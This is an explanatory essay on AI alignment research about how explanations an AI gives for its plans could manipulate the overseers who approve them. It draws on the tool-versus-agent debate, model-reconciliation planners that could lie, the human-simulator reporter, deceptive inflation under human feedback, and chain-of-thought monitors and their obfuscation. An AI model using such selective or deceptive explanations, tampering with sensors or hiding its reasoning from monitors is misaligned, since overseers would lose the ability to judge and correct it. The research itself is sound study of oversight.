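# Explanations demanded from an AI as a channel for manipulating its overseers

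## Why ask a superhuman AI to explain its plans?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. One of its older proposals is to let a system more capable than the people directing it work out a plan, but require it to explain the plan and wait for a person's approval. The person or group who gives approval is the overseer (various authors write "operator", "programmer" or "user"). The explanation is whatever the AI tells the overseer about what the plan will do and why it chose that plan. It is meant to let the overseer make an informed decision, but the AI can also use it to influence that decision. Researchers disagree about how far anyone can prevent this influence without also losing the information.

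### One task at a time

The proposal concerns task-directed AI. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes an artificial general intelligence (an AI competent across most fields) that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope so that it can be completed with a bounded amount of effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own.

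The stock example is an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* lists ways this could go wrong. The system might paint everything pink to be sure of covering every object that could count as a car. It might use white paint under pink light, because white paint is cheaper. It might build self-replicating nanomachines that keep going after the last car is done. Even an instruction to keep the impact low can backfire, since the system could reduce its noticeable effects by altering people's brains so that nobody notices the new colour. The task is deliberately silly, but serious tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, have the same structure.

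Describing a safe cure for cancer is hard, though plausibly easier than describing everything that people value. A task also has a beginning and an end, which gives people chances to step in. In the discussion beneath the Arbital article, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky outlined how this would work. People give the system a short-term objective, the system describes its plan and the probable consequences, people check the description, the system acts, and people look at the results before making the next request. In the approval step, between description and action, the overseer decides whether to let the plan proceed. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) similarly suggests that a genie, or even a sovereign, might have a preview function that describes what it will do before it does it.

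Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in the same Arbital discussion that pausing for human approval is worthwhile. A person would have to be involved in every medium- or long-term decision, which he expected to become impractical quickly, especially if that person needs advice from other AI systems that are also waiting for people. He preferred a system that predicts what a person would say and mostly acts on the prediction. If an AI were better than humans at everything, including predicting humans, he saw no reason for it to consult anyone. Yudkowsky answered that people contribute direction as well as skill. A machine may be superb at solving well-specified problems and still not use that ability for anything people would want. If he is right, the approval step is useful because it lets overseers apply their values, which they can do only to consequences they know about.

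### What overseers cannot foresee

Overseers need an AI to explain its plan when they cannot work it out themselves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates the difficulty with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all. The same difficulty can arise with a system that is not smarter than people overall, if it searches among options that people handle badly. It does not arise in tic-tac-toe, because a person can learn to play perfectly, but few tasks worth giving to a powerful AI are that small.

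In a worse case, people would fail to recognise a good plan even when shown it. The same article gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. This person would understand a proposal to run river water over some nearby surfaces, but the sketch would mean nothing to them because it depends on facts about gases that nobody yet knew. It would stay opaque until someone ran the machine or explained how it works. Running an unfamiliar machine to find out what it does is a poor policy when the effects may be irreversible, so the remaining option is to ask for an explanation.

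Overseers would want an explanation to cover the plan's predicted effects, its side effects, the reasons for it and the alternatives the AI rejected. For the pink cars, the predicted effects would include how many cars would turn pink, how soon, by what means and with what confidence. For side effects, Yudkowsky proposed in the Arbital discussion that the system avoid needless effects of every kind and report the large ones it still expects, so that it does not have to decide alone which of them people would count as harm. Reasons can expose misunderstandings that a list of effects can hide. An AI that proposes white paint "because it will look pink under the new street lamps" has plainly misunderstood the task. Rejected alternatives show overseers what they give up by agreeing. Many people would choose a slower plan that did the job without nanomachines at twice the cost, but they could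 only do so if they knew about it.

### Accurate and faithful explanations

An overseer can ask an AI to forecast its plan's effects or to give its reasons for the plan, and the AI can get one right and the other wrong. An explanation is *accurate* if it helps the overseer predict what the plan will do, including anything that would make the overseer reject it. It is *faithful* if it reports the considerations that actually produced the plan.

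Suppose overseers want to rid a lake of an invasive mussel, and the AI proposes a chemical. It explains that the chemical will kill the mussels within six weeks, kill about a third of the native clams, and break down by autumn. All of this is true, so the overseers can make an informed decision. The AI adds that it chose this chemical because it breaks down faster than any other. The chemical does break down faster, but that played no part in the AI's search, which selected it because the plan resembled others that the same overseers had approved. The explanation is accurate about the plan's effects but unfaithful to how the AI chose it. Now suppose instead that the AI sets out every consideration that led it to the plan, including a mistaken estimate that the clams will survive. This explanation is faithful but inaccurate. A complete log of the computation would be even more faithful, but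 it would contain billions of steps and be useless for predicting what will happen to the lake.

For the single decision about the lake, the overseers need accuracy. Faithfulness helps over many decisions, because an overseer who knows that the AI tends to choose plans like those approved before can guess where a later proposal may go wrong.

### From a map program to plan verification

The hope that a machine might display its plans goes back to an argument over whether AI safety research was worth funding. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had doubts about the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He discussed them with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought the work important. Over a phone call and several weeks of email, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, went through the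 design of an AI that would work like Google Maps. The user states a goal, and the program returns instructions and a picture of the intermediate and final outcomes. A user who dislikes the answer can add a constraint, such as a preferred road, and get another answer.

Karnofsky wrote the design out as a few lines of pseudocode. The program turns the user's request into a measure of what the user wants, predicts the outcome of each possible action, and scores each outcome against that measure. It then reports the best action, whereas an autonomous system would carry it out. The report breaks the action into its parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions. Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of these functions would worry him, and Tallinn named the one that makes the predictions. Tallinn had also pointed out that a trivial "master" program could query the system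 and act on its answers, with no person in between.

Karnofsky published the argument in 2012 as the second objection in a long critique of the Institute. The LessWrong forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces it. He called the reporting machine a "tool" and the acting machine an "agent". Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action, its likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. In Karnofsky's view, neither of the tool's steps, nor the two together, instructs the program to maximise anything. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw "no reason to expect intentional trickery or manipulation" in how it displayed the results. He also thought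 the two steps were easy to separate, since nearly all existing software already kept them apart.

Karnofsky's summary is supposed to be both accurate and faithful, which is a reasonable expectation for a route map. The program scores routes by things like distance and likely traffic, which are much the same things drivers care about, and a driver who gets a bad route finds out within the hour. Human designers also decided in advance how to draw a route on a screen. A system that plans in every field would have to work out for itself what to show about each new plan, so it would need a standard for what makes an explanation good. The pseudocode doesn't include one, and Yudkowsky replied in the same year that the reporting step has hidden dangers of its own. Karnofsky had thought the tool–agent distinction was a likely reason AI experts seemed so unconcerned. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed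 My Mind About* (2016), published on the website of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he had changed his view as he came to know the researchers better.

In March 2016, Yudkowsky stated the problem more exactly in *Safe plan identification and verification*. People give a task-directed AI training cases, answers to its queries and abstract instructions. From these, the AI must be able to (a) identify outcomes in which it has fulfilled the task and (b) generate an acceptable plan for reaching one of them without bad side effects. The user must then be able to (c) verify that the plan is acceptable by asking further questions. Yudkowsky treated this problem as separate from the others involved in building such an AI, such as making it accept correction.

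An AI could meet conditions (a) and (b) and still leave its overseers with an excellent plan that they have no grounds to approve. Condition (c) is meant to address this. It improves on Karnofsky's display in one respect, because the overseers choose the questions and can ask about subjects the AI left out of its summary. But the answers come from the system that made the plan, and researchers dispute whether checking a plan is much easier than making one.

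### The overseer model

An AI needs some information about a person to explain anything to them. It must at least know their language, and a good explanation also depends on what they already know and are likely to ask. An *overseer model* is the AI's internal representation of how its overseers think and how they will react. It may range from a simple rule that they read English and dislike jargon to a model detailed enough to predict which of two true sentences will make a particular engineer withhold her approval. A system could acquire an overseer model by learning from many examples of people reading explanations, without programmers building it in separately. In 2011, Tallinn suggested that Karnofsky's map-like AI might be safe only because it was well below human level in some crucial respect, and gave the ability to model and predict humans as one of two examples.

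An example in Arbital's list of open problems shows how such a model could matter. One user waves strawberries and other objects in front of a camera, and a second user presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. These lessons fit both "strawberries" and "events that make the second user press the button" equally well. A system that has learned the latter as its goal could study the second user's psychology to find ways to get the button pressed without strawberries. The list also includes the problem of hypothetical questions. If someone asks how, in principle, the AI might paint cars pink, it should answer without planning how to persuade its programmers to do the painting.

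A machine can learn to pass a check without doing the task, even when there is no mind for it to model. A comment on the same Arbital article describes a case from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. A robot had to put a block into a slot, and it used cameras to judge whether it had succeeded. It learned to hold the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. As the commenter remembered it, the researchers solved the problem by adding data on the positions of the robot's joints. An overseer's blind spots are harder to find, and an extra sensor can't cover them.

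In the Arbital discussion, Yudkowsky raised a similar worry with Christiano, that other pressures in the planning might produce a proposal that the AI correctly predicts its overseer will accept, and that kills the overseer. Christiano thought a trained classifier could pick out most of the instructions that a person would vigorously object to. He granted that something might go wrong if the plans were themselves optimised to get past the classifier, which he thought should never happen. Requiring an AI to explain its plans for approval comes close to creating that situation, with a person in place of the classifier. The AI writes both the plan and the explanation, and the overseer's answer depends on both. If the AI models the overseer well enough, it can predict the answer before it asks, and can change the answer by wording the explanation differently.

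## What separates explaining a plan from manipulating the person who approves it?

Nobody can explain a large plan in full. In his 2012 *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky imagined asking Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move. The complete answer is a search tree with billions of possible sequences of moves. A usable answer leaves out nearly all of it, and what it keeps depends on who is asking. People also tailor their explanations to each other. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues point out in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) that doctors give patients less detail than they give other doctors, and that students learn Newton's physics before Einstein's. Omission and tailoring can't be enough to make an explanation manipulative, because every explanation involves both.

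An AI that explains a plan has to leave some things out and choose some framing, but these choices aren't always innocent. It matters what the AI bases them on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a surgeon who can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. Some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival figure. Because the surgeon has to put one figure first, some writers conclude that deliberately choosing the order can't be manipulative. The entry compares this to a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into people, but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes.

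### Three accounts of manipulation

In the lake example, the AI proposes killing the invasive mussels with a chemical that will also kill about a third of the native clams. Suppose the overseers care about the clams and would refuse the plan if they knew. The AI could make a *false statement*, that the clams will survive. It could give a *selective account*, saying truthfully that the mussels will be gone in six weeks and the chemical will be gone by autumn, but omitting the clams. Or it could offer a *simplification*, reporting all three effects but reducing forty pages on water depth and temperature to "about a third of the clams will die". A good definition of manipulation should include the false statement and the selective account, but not the simplification.

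On some accounts, manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers things like subliminal advertising but none of the three explanations, because the overseers read each one and think it over. A looser version, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what has to stay hidden: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the way someone produced the influence. Overseers already know that an AI wrote the explanation and that their approval is at stake. If hiding facts is what counts, the definition condemns the selective explanation, but also the simplification, which hides forty pages of facts. The definition also misses open manipulation, such as a teenager nagging for a new phone or an AI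 resubmitting a rejected plan every morning until its overseers give in.

Another family of views treats manipulation as trickery that produces faulty states of mind. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, beliefs ought to be true, emotions ought to suit the situation, and attention ought to go to what matters most for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards. This sorts the lake cases correctly. The false statement produces a false belief, the selective account draws attention away from the clams, and the simplification leaves the overseers with roughly the right picture. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adopts a similar definition for testing AI models, with deception as the special case in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine what is faulty. If the AI sincerely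 but wrongly predicts that the clams will survive, it gives the overseers a false belief that it does not regard as faulty. That is manipulation under some versions of the view and a mistake under others.

Klenk prefers to focus on how the influencer chose the method, and says a manipulator disregards whether it reveals good reasons to the other person. Moti Gorin similarly describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. If the AI chose its words only for their effect on approval, both the false statement and the selective account are manipulative. The simplification is manipulative too if the AI mentioned the clams only because it predicted that a frank-sounding number would persuade the overseers to approve. This verdict is odd, because the statement only helped the overseers. But an AI that chooses its words this way will leave out the clams whenever it predicts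 that doing so is more likely to win approval.

Klenk's account also suits machines, which may have no intentions in the human sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests variations of a website and keeps the ones that sell more. It may end up with the same tricks a dishonest salesman would choose. Some philosophers would say the algorithm manipulates only in a loose sense, but on Klenk's view a lack of concern for people's reasons is enough to count as manipulation. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will draw a sharp line. He thinks manipulation is a cluster of features, most of which come in degrees. Overseers don't need a sharp line, but they still have to decide which explanations to act on.

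### Two working tests

The accounts of manipulation based on trickery and on indifference suggest asking whether an explanation improves the overseers' predictions about the plan, and whether the AI would have said the same thing if the plan had been bad.

To apply the prediction test, someone could ask the overseers, before and after they read the explanation, what they expect to happen to the lake. The selective account improves their forecasts for the mussels and the chemical, but it probably worsens their forecast for the clams, because they will take the omission as a sign that there is nothing to report. The account therefore fails, because the test has to give most weight to the predictions on which the decision depends, and the clams are what would make the overseers refuse. The test also allows some false statements. Newton's physics is not strictly correct, but a student who learns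 it gets much better at predicting where a ball will land.

Medical law sets a somewhat stricter standard for what a person must be told. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) cites *Chester v Afshar*, a 2004 British case in which the court found against a surgeon who had not mentioned a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation. By that standard, overseers are entitled to hear about anything serious enough to consider, even if they would have approved the plan anyway.

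The second question is whether the AI would have said the same thing about a bad plan. Suppose the chemical killed every clam in the lake. If the AI would still have told its overseers only about the mussels and the autumn, its statement gave them no evidence about whether to worry about the clams. *Truthful AI* (2021) similarly defines a lie as a false statement "strategically selected and optimised for the speaker's benefit" with little or no regard for truth. Without the word "false", the definition would also cover selective accounts. *Transparency* (2017) warns that a company may choose, from many faithful explanations, one that serves its own goals.

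The two tests can disagree. An AI that wrongly predicts the clams will survive, and says so, fails the prediction test but passes the bad-plan test if it would have reported dead clams had it foreseen them. This is an honest error, and better forecasting would fix it. An AI that mentions the clams only because candour is persuasive passes the prediction test but fails the bad-plan test. Its overseers can safely act on what it told them this time, but they have no reason to trust its next explanation. The bad-plan test is harder to run, since it depends on an explanation the AI never gave. Overseers could get some evidence by asking the AI to explain plans they already know are bad, provided the AI can't tell which ones those are.

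### Model reconciliation

In automated planning, a program called a planner works out a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. Researchers have written algorithms that choose what to tell a person about the plan. Older planners explained a plan in terms of their own description of the task, which mostly helped experts who already knew that description. Chakraborti and colleagues proposed that a person finds a plan puzzling because their model of the task differs from the planner's, and that an explanation should correct the differences that matter. They call this *model reconciliation*.

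1. The planner holds its own model of the task, R, which lists the starting facts, the goal, and the requirements, effects and cost of each action. It also holds H, an estimate of the human's model.
2. It finds the plan that is cheapest in R.
3. If that plan is also cheapest in H, there is nothing to explain. Otherwise, the planner lists the differences between R and H.
4. It tries out corrections to H, starting with the smallest sets. Every correction must agree with R.
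5. It stops at the first corrected model in which its plan costs no more than any alternative, and those corrections become the explanation.

In their example, a Fetch, which is a wheeled robot with an arm, has to carry a block across a room. It plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, drive, and put the block down. The human doesn't know that the robot might topple if it drives with its arm out, so tucking looks like a waste of effort. Telling the human that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the plan. The human also doesn't know that driving requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically, but the explanation leaves out both facts.

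The omission can make the plan look wrong again later. If the human finds out that the torso must be down, but not that tucking lowers it, they will expect a separate crouching step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of explanation, called *monotonic*, after which the plan still looks best whatever further true corrections the human receives.

The researchers tested how much an explanation could leave out by randomly deleting parts of the human's model in three standard planning problems. In two of the problems, with ten differences between the models, the shortest explanations needed one to three corrections. In the third, with five differences, they needed four or five. Monotonic explanations were at most three corrections longer, but some took over half an hour to compute.

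The method assumes that the human accepts every correction and can plan as well as the planner, but an overseer of a superhuman AI cannot plan that well. A subtler problem is that the search stops when the human would agree with the plan, whether or not they could predict its effects. Their agreement is justified only because the plan is the best one in R and every correction is true according to R.

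The models also include goals and penalties. If the planner at the lake assigned no penalty to dead clams, it would treat the overseers' concern for clams as one more error to correct. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the human to argue back and change the planner's model instead, but the search itself only changes the human's model to match the planner's more closely. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) gives the human more control by letting them ask why the plan doesn't do something else. The planner treats the question as a new constraint on the problem. Overseers could ask for a plan that spares the clams and see what they would have to give up, but only if they already suspect the clams are in danger.

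### The same search without the truth constraint

Chakraborti and colleagues noted that a planner could deceive people if its corrections no longer had to agree with its own model. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) illustrates this with two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. One takes a long detour. The other can't see why, because they have only the original floor plan, which shows a door on the left leading straight to the destination. Rubble beyond that door blocks the way in several places.

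To illustrate the search, suppose three passages lead on from the left door. They take 4, 5 and 6 minutes on the old plan, but rubble blocks all of them, and the detour takes 9 minutes.

| What the teammate hears | Corrections | Best route in the teammate's updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | First passage, 4 minutes |
| Rubble blocks the first passage | 1 | Second passage, 5 minutes |
| Rubble blocks the first and second passages | 2 | Third passage, 6 minutes |
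| Rubble blocks all three passages | 3 | The detour, 9 minutes |
| Something blocks the left door (false) | 1 | The detour, 9 minutes |

The shortest true explanation that works has three corrections. Without the truth constraint, the search returns the lie about the door, which has only one. The planner has no hostile goal, and the detour is the best route, but the teammate now has a false belief about a working door and might not use it to get survivors out. A planner free to invent facts could also justify a much worse plan by claiming that the detour is blocked too.

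An explanation can also justify a worse plan using only true statements. Suppose the earthquake also opened a gap in a wall that allows a 7-minute route, and only the planner knows about it. If the planner proposes the 9-minute detour and mentions the rubble but not the gap, the detour will look best to the teammate. Normal model reconciliation rules this out by starting from the planner's best plan. The monotonic requirement also rules it out, because learning about the gap would change the teammate's mind. That requirement comes close to what overseers want from an honest selection of facts, which is that nothing left out would have changed their decision. However, the planner itself checks whether the requirement is met, using its own model.

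Even an honest planner can have some choice of explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there can be several shortest explanations, and that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. A planner could pick whichever one pleases people most.

In the earthquake example, a true explanation, that the left and right blocks don't connect on that floor, is just as short as the lie. Chakraborti and Kambhampati included both explanations in a survey of 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of these, 49 imagined explaining their route to a human teammate, 50 judged a robot explaining itself to a human, and 48 imagined explaining themselves to a robot. All three groups rated each behaviour on a five-point scale.

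Respondents leaned towards accepting the lie about the door, and about 60% of those with a robot teammate viewed it positively. That support disappeared when they were told that the teammate would probably find out, except among people lying to a robot. The true statement about the blocks got more support, although respondents were told that the explainer had not reasoned that way while planning. More than half of the people with a human teammate approved of it, and only 15% objected. Support was higher still in the groups with robots. In this report's terms, they were happy with an explanation that was accurate but not faithful. The survey measured opinions about an imaginary rescue, so it can't show whether such explanations would fool anyone. Later experiments with language models have tested that.

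### Is the difference only verbal?

In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky tried to describe "show the user a plan" as a computation. The program would model the user and the world, predict how well the user's beliefs would match the world after each possible explanation, and use those predictions to select an explanation. One objection is that this erases the line between informing and manipulating. If choosing words for their effect on someone's mind is suspect, then every good teacher is a manipulator. Google Maps also seems to be a counterexample, since it informs millions of drivers without manipulating them.

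The objection is right that an honest planner and a dishonest one can both use a model of the listener to predict what each sentence will do, as the earthquake example shows. But the *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* itself distinguishes between the things a program might select for. If it selects for the accuracy of the user's beliefs, it has a reason to tell the truth. If it selects for a good outcome by its own standards, it may tell the user something false that leads there. If it selects for the user's happiness, it may try to talk them into taking drugs. The same program would say different things in each case, so the difference between explaining and manipulating is more than a matter of wording.

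Selecting for accuracy can also go wrong, because an AI can make its own forecast come true. The reply repeats an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that he will die soon and that nothing can prevent it. It has predicted that he will kill himself on hearing this, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast correct. The answer would pass a careless version of the prediction test, so an explanation should count as accurate only if it fits the patient's beliefs to the facts without changing those facts to match the forecast. The bad-plan test catches the problem directly, because the AI could have given the same answer to someone with a curable disease.

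Yudkowsky's argument applies only to systems that compose an explanation by predicting how a particular person will react. Google Maps does not do this, and people can dispute how many useful planners would have to. Yudkowsky makes a separate claim in *User manipulation*, a short wiki entry: an AI whose goal involves dealing with its users has, by default, an incentive to influence them. For instance, an AI that follows instructions will forecast more success if people give it easier ones. This prediction about how such systems will behave only makes sense as a warning if informing people differs from manipulating them.

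## Why would demanding explanations select for approval rather than accuracy?

A program that explains its plans has to choose its explanations as well as its plans. In Karnofsky's pseudocode, a single function called "report" makes that choice. In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky listed this function among four parts of the design whose workings nobody had specified, along with the parts that work out what the user wants, predict the world and search for a plan. In Yudkowsky's version, the program picks an explanation based on how it expects that explanation to affect the user's beliefs.

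The reply also describes how designers could build such a program unintentionally. A planning system recommends a DNA sequence that it claims will produce a protein that cures cancer. People ask why, but they can't work out how the protein will fold, so they have to take the answer on faith. After a dozen answers like this, they add understandability to the program's goals. The program now scores plans partly by what its users think, so it can get a better score by changing what they think.

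### The user inside the formula

Yudkowsky (2016), in *User maximization*, turned this into a general principle. Anyone who tells an AI to maximise a quantity that includes an interaction with the user has told it to optimise the user. His example is an AI that chooses whatever policy maximises the probability that it will carry out the user's instructions. If the instructions are a constant, fixed before the AI starts planning, it can score well only by following them. If they are a variable that the AI's behaviour can affect, its score is a sum over all the instructions *i* that the user might give:

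score = Σ P(user gives *i*) × P(AI carries out *i*)

The AI can then raise its score by making easy instructions more likely. At the lake, it might have a 60% chance of getting rid of the mussels but a 99% chance of completing a survey of them. If it persuades the overseers to ask for the survey instead, its score rises from 0.60 to 0.99, but the mussels remain in the lake.

An AI that needs approval for a plan *p* is in a similar position if it looks for the explanation *e* that maximises P(approval | *p*, *e*). Accuracy doesn't appear in this expression, so it matters only as far as it persuades the overseers. The AI's final goal needn't have anything to do with people. Yudkowsky notes that an AI that wants to improve itself will, by default, also want its programmers not to interfere.

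Designers could replace approval with a better quantity, such as how well the overseers do in a quiz about the plan. The AI might then explain only what the quiz is likely to cover, or choose a plan so simple that the overseers can get little wrong. Arbital lists the open problem of having an AI explain things to its programmers without making the programmers part of a maximisation, even when the quantity maximised is how well the AI has explained.

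The argument that a demand for explanations favours approval over accuracy has four premises:

1. Overseers make mistakes, so some bad plans have explanations that would win approval.
2. Some process keeps the explanations that win approval and discards others.
3. That process has enough explanations to choose from, and enough information about the overseers, to find their mistakes.
4. Nothing else in the system favours accuracy strongly enough to make up for this.

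Hardly anyone disputes that overseers make mistakes, since they wouldn't need explanations if they could judge the plans unaided. The other premises are more contentious, but none of them requires the AI to be hostile or to want to deceive anyone.

### Three places where selection can act

While planning, an AI can draft many explanations, use its model of its overseers to predict how they would react to each, and present the one they are most likely to approve. This requires a good model of the overseers, but the AI can compare thousands of candidates for a single decision, and the overseers see only the one it presents.

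Training can also select for approval, because people rate explanations and the training process adjusts the system to produce more of the kind they rated highly. The trained system may just have habits that people rewarded, without ever comparing two explanations or predicting anyone's reaction.

Developers also select for approval. If a system's explanations seem odd or unconvincing, they keep changing it until the explanations satisfy them. The AI doesn't need a model of its overseers for this to happen, just as a plant doesn't need a model of the gardener who saves its seeds.

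Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare the first and last of these processes using the example of a mass transit system for a new city. An AI designs transit systems for made-up cities, and people review the results. The designs seem reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other evidence in their favour. People must then decide whether to run the AI on the real city and build what it proposes.

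Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends partly on whether the AI modelled humans. If it had information about trains and passengers but none about what its overseers find convincing, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also had information about what looks good to them, it may have produced a design that appeals to them more than it serves the city. The overseers want an *independent audit*, meaning a check whose standard did not shape the thing being checked. Their judgement cannot provide one if the AI used a model of that judgement to produce the design. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. The higher the student's mark, the less it reveals about how well they know the subject.

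Removing the overseer model only partly solves the problem. Developers who see a strange design will probably reject it and debug the system, which over many versions favours systems whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop" optimisation and consider it weaker than the "in-loop" kind, where the AI optimises against a model of human judgement. In-loop selection happens far more often. A team might rebuild a system twenty times in a year, while the system could compare twenty explanations before each answer. This difference is one reason Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on AI that does not model humans.

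### The human simulator

Training falls partly on each side of that contrast. It happens outside the finished system, but it can involve millions of small adjustments and can leave the system with a model of its overseer that nobody designed. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how this could happen even if people reward only correct answers.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that controls a vault with a diamond inside. The AI considers sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But the AI must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, because otherwise it couldn't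 predict what the camera would show. So the designers add a *reporter*, a component that can use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases people can't follow.

Training could produce either of two reporters:

- A *direct translator* takes what the AI has worked out and puts it into human terms. The AI might represent the vault as a list of what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The translator finds the diamond in the list and reports which description fits.
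- A *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

In the simple cases, people's beliefs are correct, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there: the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Attaching a simulator to the vault would also restore the AI's original incentive to take actions that fool people.

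Mistakes in the training data make matters worse. If people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong, a perfect translator agrees with 980 of the labels, while a perfect simulator agrees with all 1,000. Training then favours the simulator because it reproduces the mistakes. If the labels contain no mistakes, Christiano and his colleagues don't claim to know which reporter training would find. They think it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way to answer, since the AI already has the information. But they are looking for training strategies that work in the worst case, so they reject a strategy if they find a believable counterexample. The human simulator counterexample shows that an AI could answer well in training and badly later, but not how often to expect this.

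### When is a high rating as good as the truth?

If overseers' ratings contained no errors that the system could exploit, rewarding approval would do no harm. Arbital's *Informed oversight* formalizes this condition with an agent, B, that rewards another agent, A, for its output *y*. B cares about the output's true value U(*y*) but can only give a rating B(*y*). The rating is an "efficient" estimate relative to A if, roughly, A can't predict where it will be too high. In that case, A can't expect any strategy to earn more reward than aiming for a high U(*y*). The condition is hard to meet even when B is smarter than A. For example, an art student who copies an obscure painting knows where the picture came from, but an examiner with much more expertise may not.

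*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* is a common way of training on approval. People compare examples of a system's behaviour, and the training rewards whatever they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a theorem about what can go wrong when people see only part of what happens. Suppose the policy they rate highest isn't actually the best, and they rate the best one lower. Compared with the best policy, the top-rated one must then show at least one of two faults. *Deceptive inflation* means that it earns a better score while making people overestimate its performance more. *Overjustification* means that it sacrifices real performance to stop them from underestimating it. At the lake, an AI could inflate its results by treating the mussels only where inspectors take samples. It could overjustify itself by spending half the budget on showing the inspectors things that have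 no bearing on the mussels. The theorem holds on average, so it doesn't predict what will happen in each individual case, and it doesn't determine how large either fault will be.

Training can shape explanations even when nobody meant to grade them. Many current AI systems write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a monitor that reads this reasoning can catch misbehaviour far better than one that sees only actions and outputs. This gives developers a reason to reward models for reasoning that satisfies the monitor, but the reasoning may then lose its value as evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, all else being equal, developers prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

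Training that grades only the final answer may still select for safe-looking reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise to producing safe-looking reasoning. And because a model's later words depend on its earlier ones, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning.

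Developers have also trained on a model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to the oversight signal used in training. OpenAI had a similar accident, in which the affected grader handled 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* considers what could have happened if the model had mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of those attempts and the grader had penalized it each time. Only 15 in a million training attempts would have carried the penalty, but the model might still have learned to stop mentioning the goal, without any change in its overall score for how easy its reasoning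 was to monitor. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

### A worked example

A simple example shows how much selection could matter. Suppose an AI draws up 1,000 plans, of which 100 are good and 900 are bad, and writes one explanation for each without considering how the overseers will react. An explanation convinces them with probability 0.9 if the plan is good and 0.1 if it is bad, so they approve 90 good plans and 90 bad ones. Half of the approved plans are good, compared with one in ten of the original plans.

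Now let the AI write *n* explanations of each plan and use a perfect overseer model to pick the most convincing. A bad plan fails only if none of its explanations would have worked. If the explanations succeed or fail independently, this has probability 0.9ⁿ. The chance that an approved plan is good becomes

0.1(1 − 0.1ⁿ) / [0.1(1 − 0.1ⁿ) + 0.9(1 − 0.9ⁿ)]

| Explanations to choose from | Good plans approved, of 100 | Bad plans approved, of 900 | Share of approved plans that are good |
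|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2 | 99 | 171 | 37% |
| 5 | 100 | 369 | 21% |
| 10 | 100 | 586 | 15% |
| 50 | 100 | 895 | 10% |

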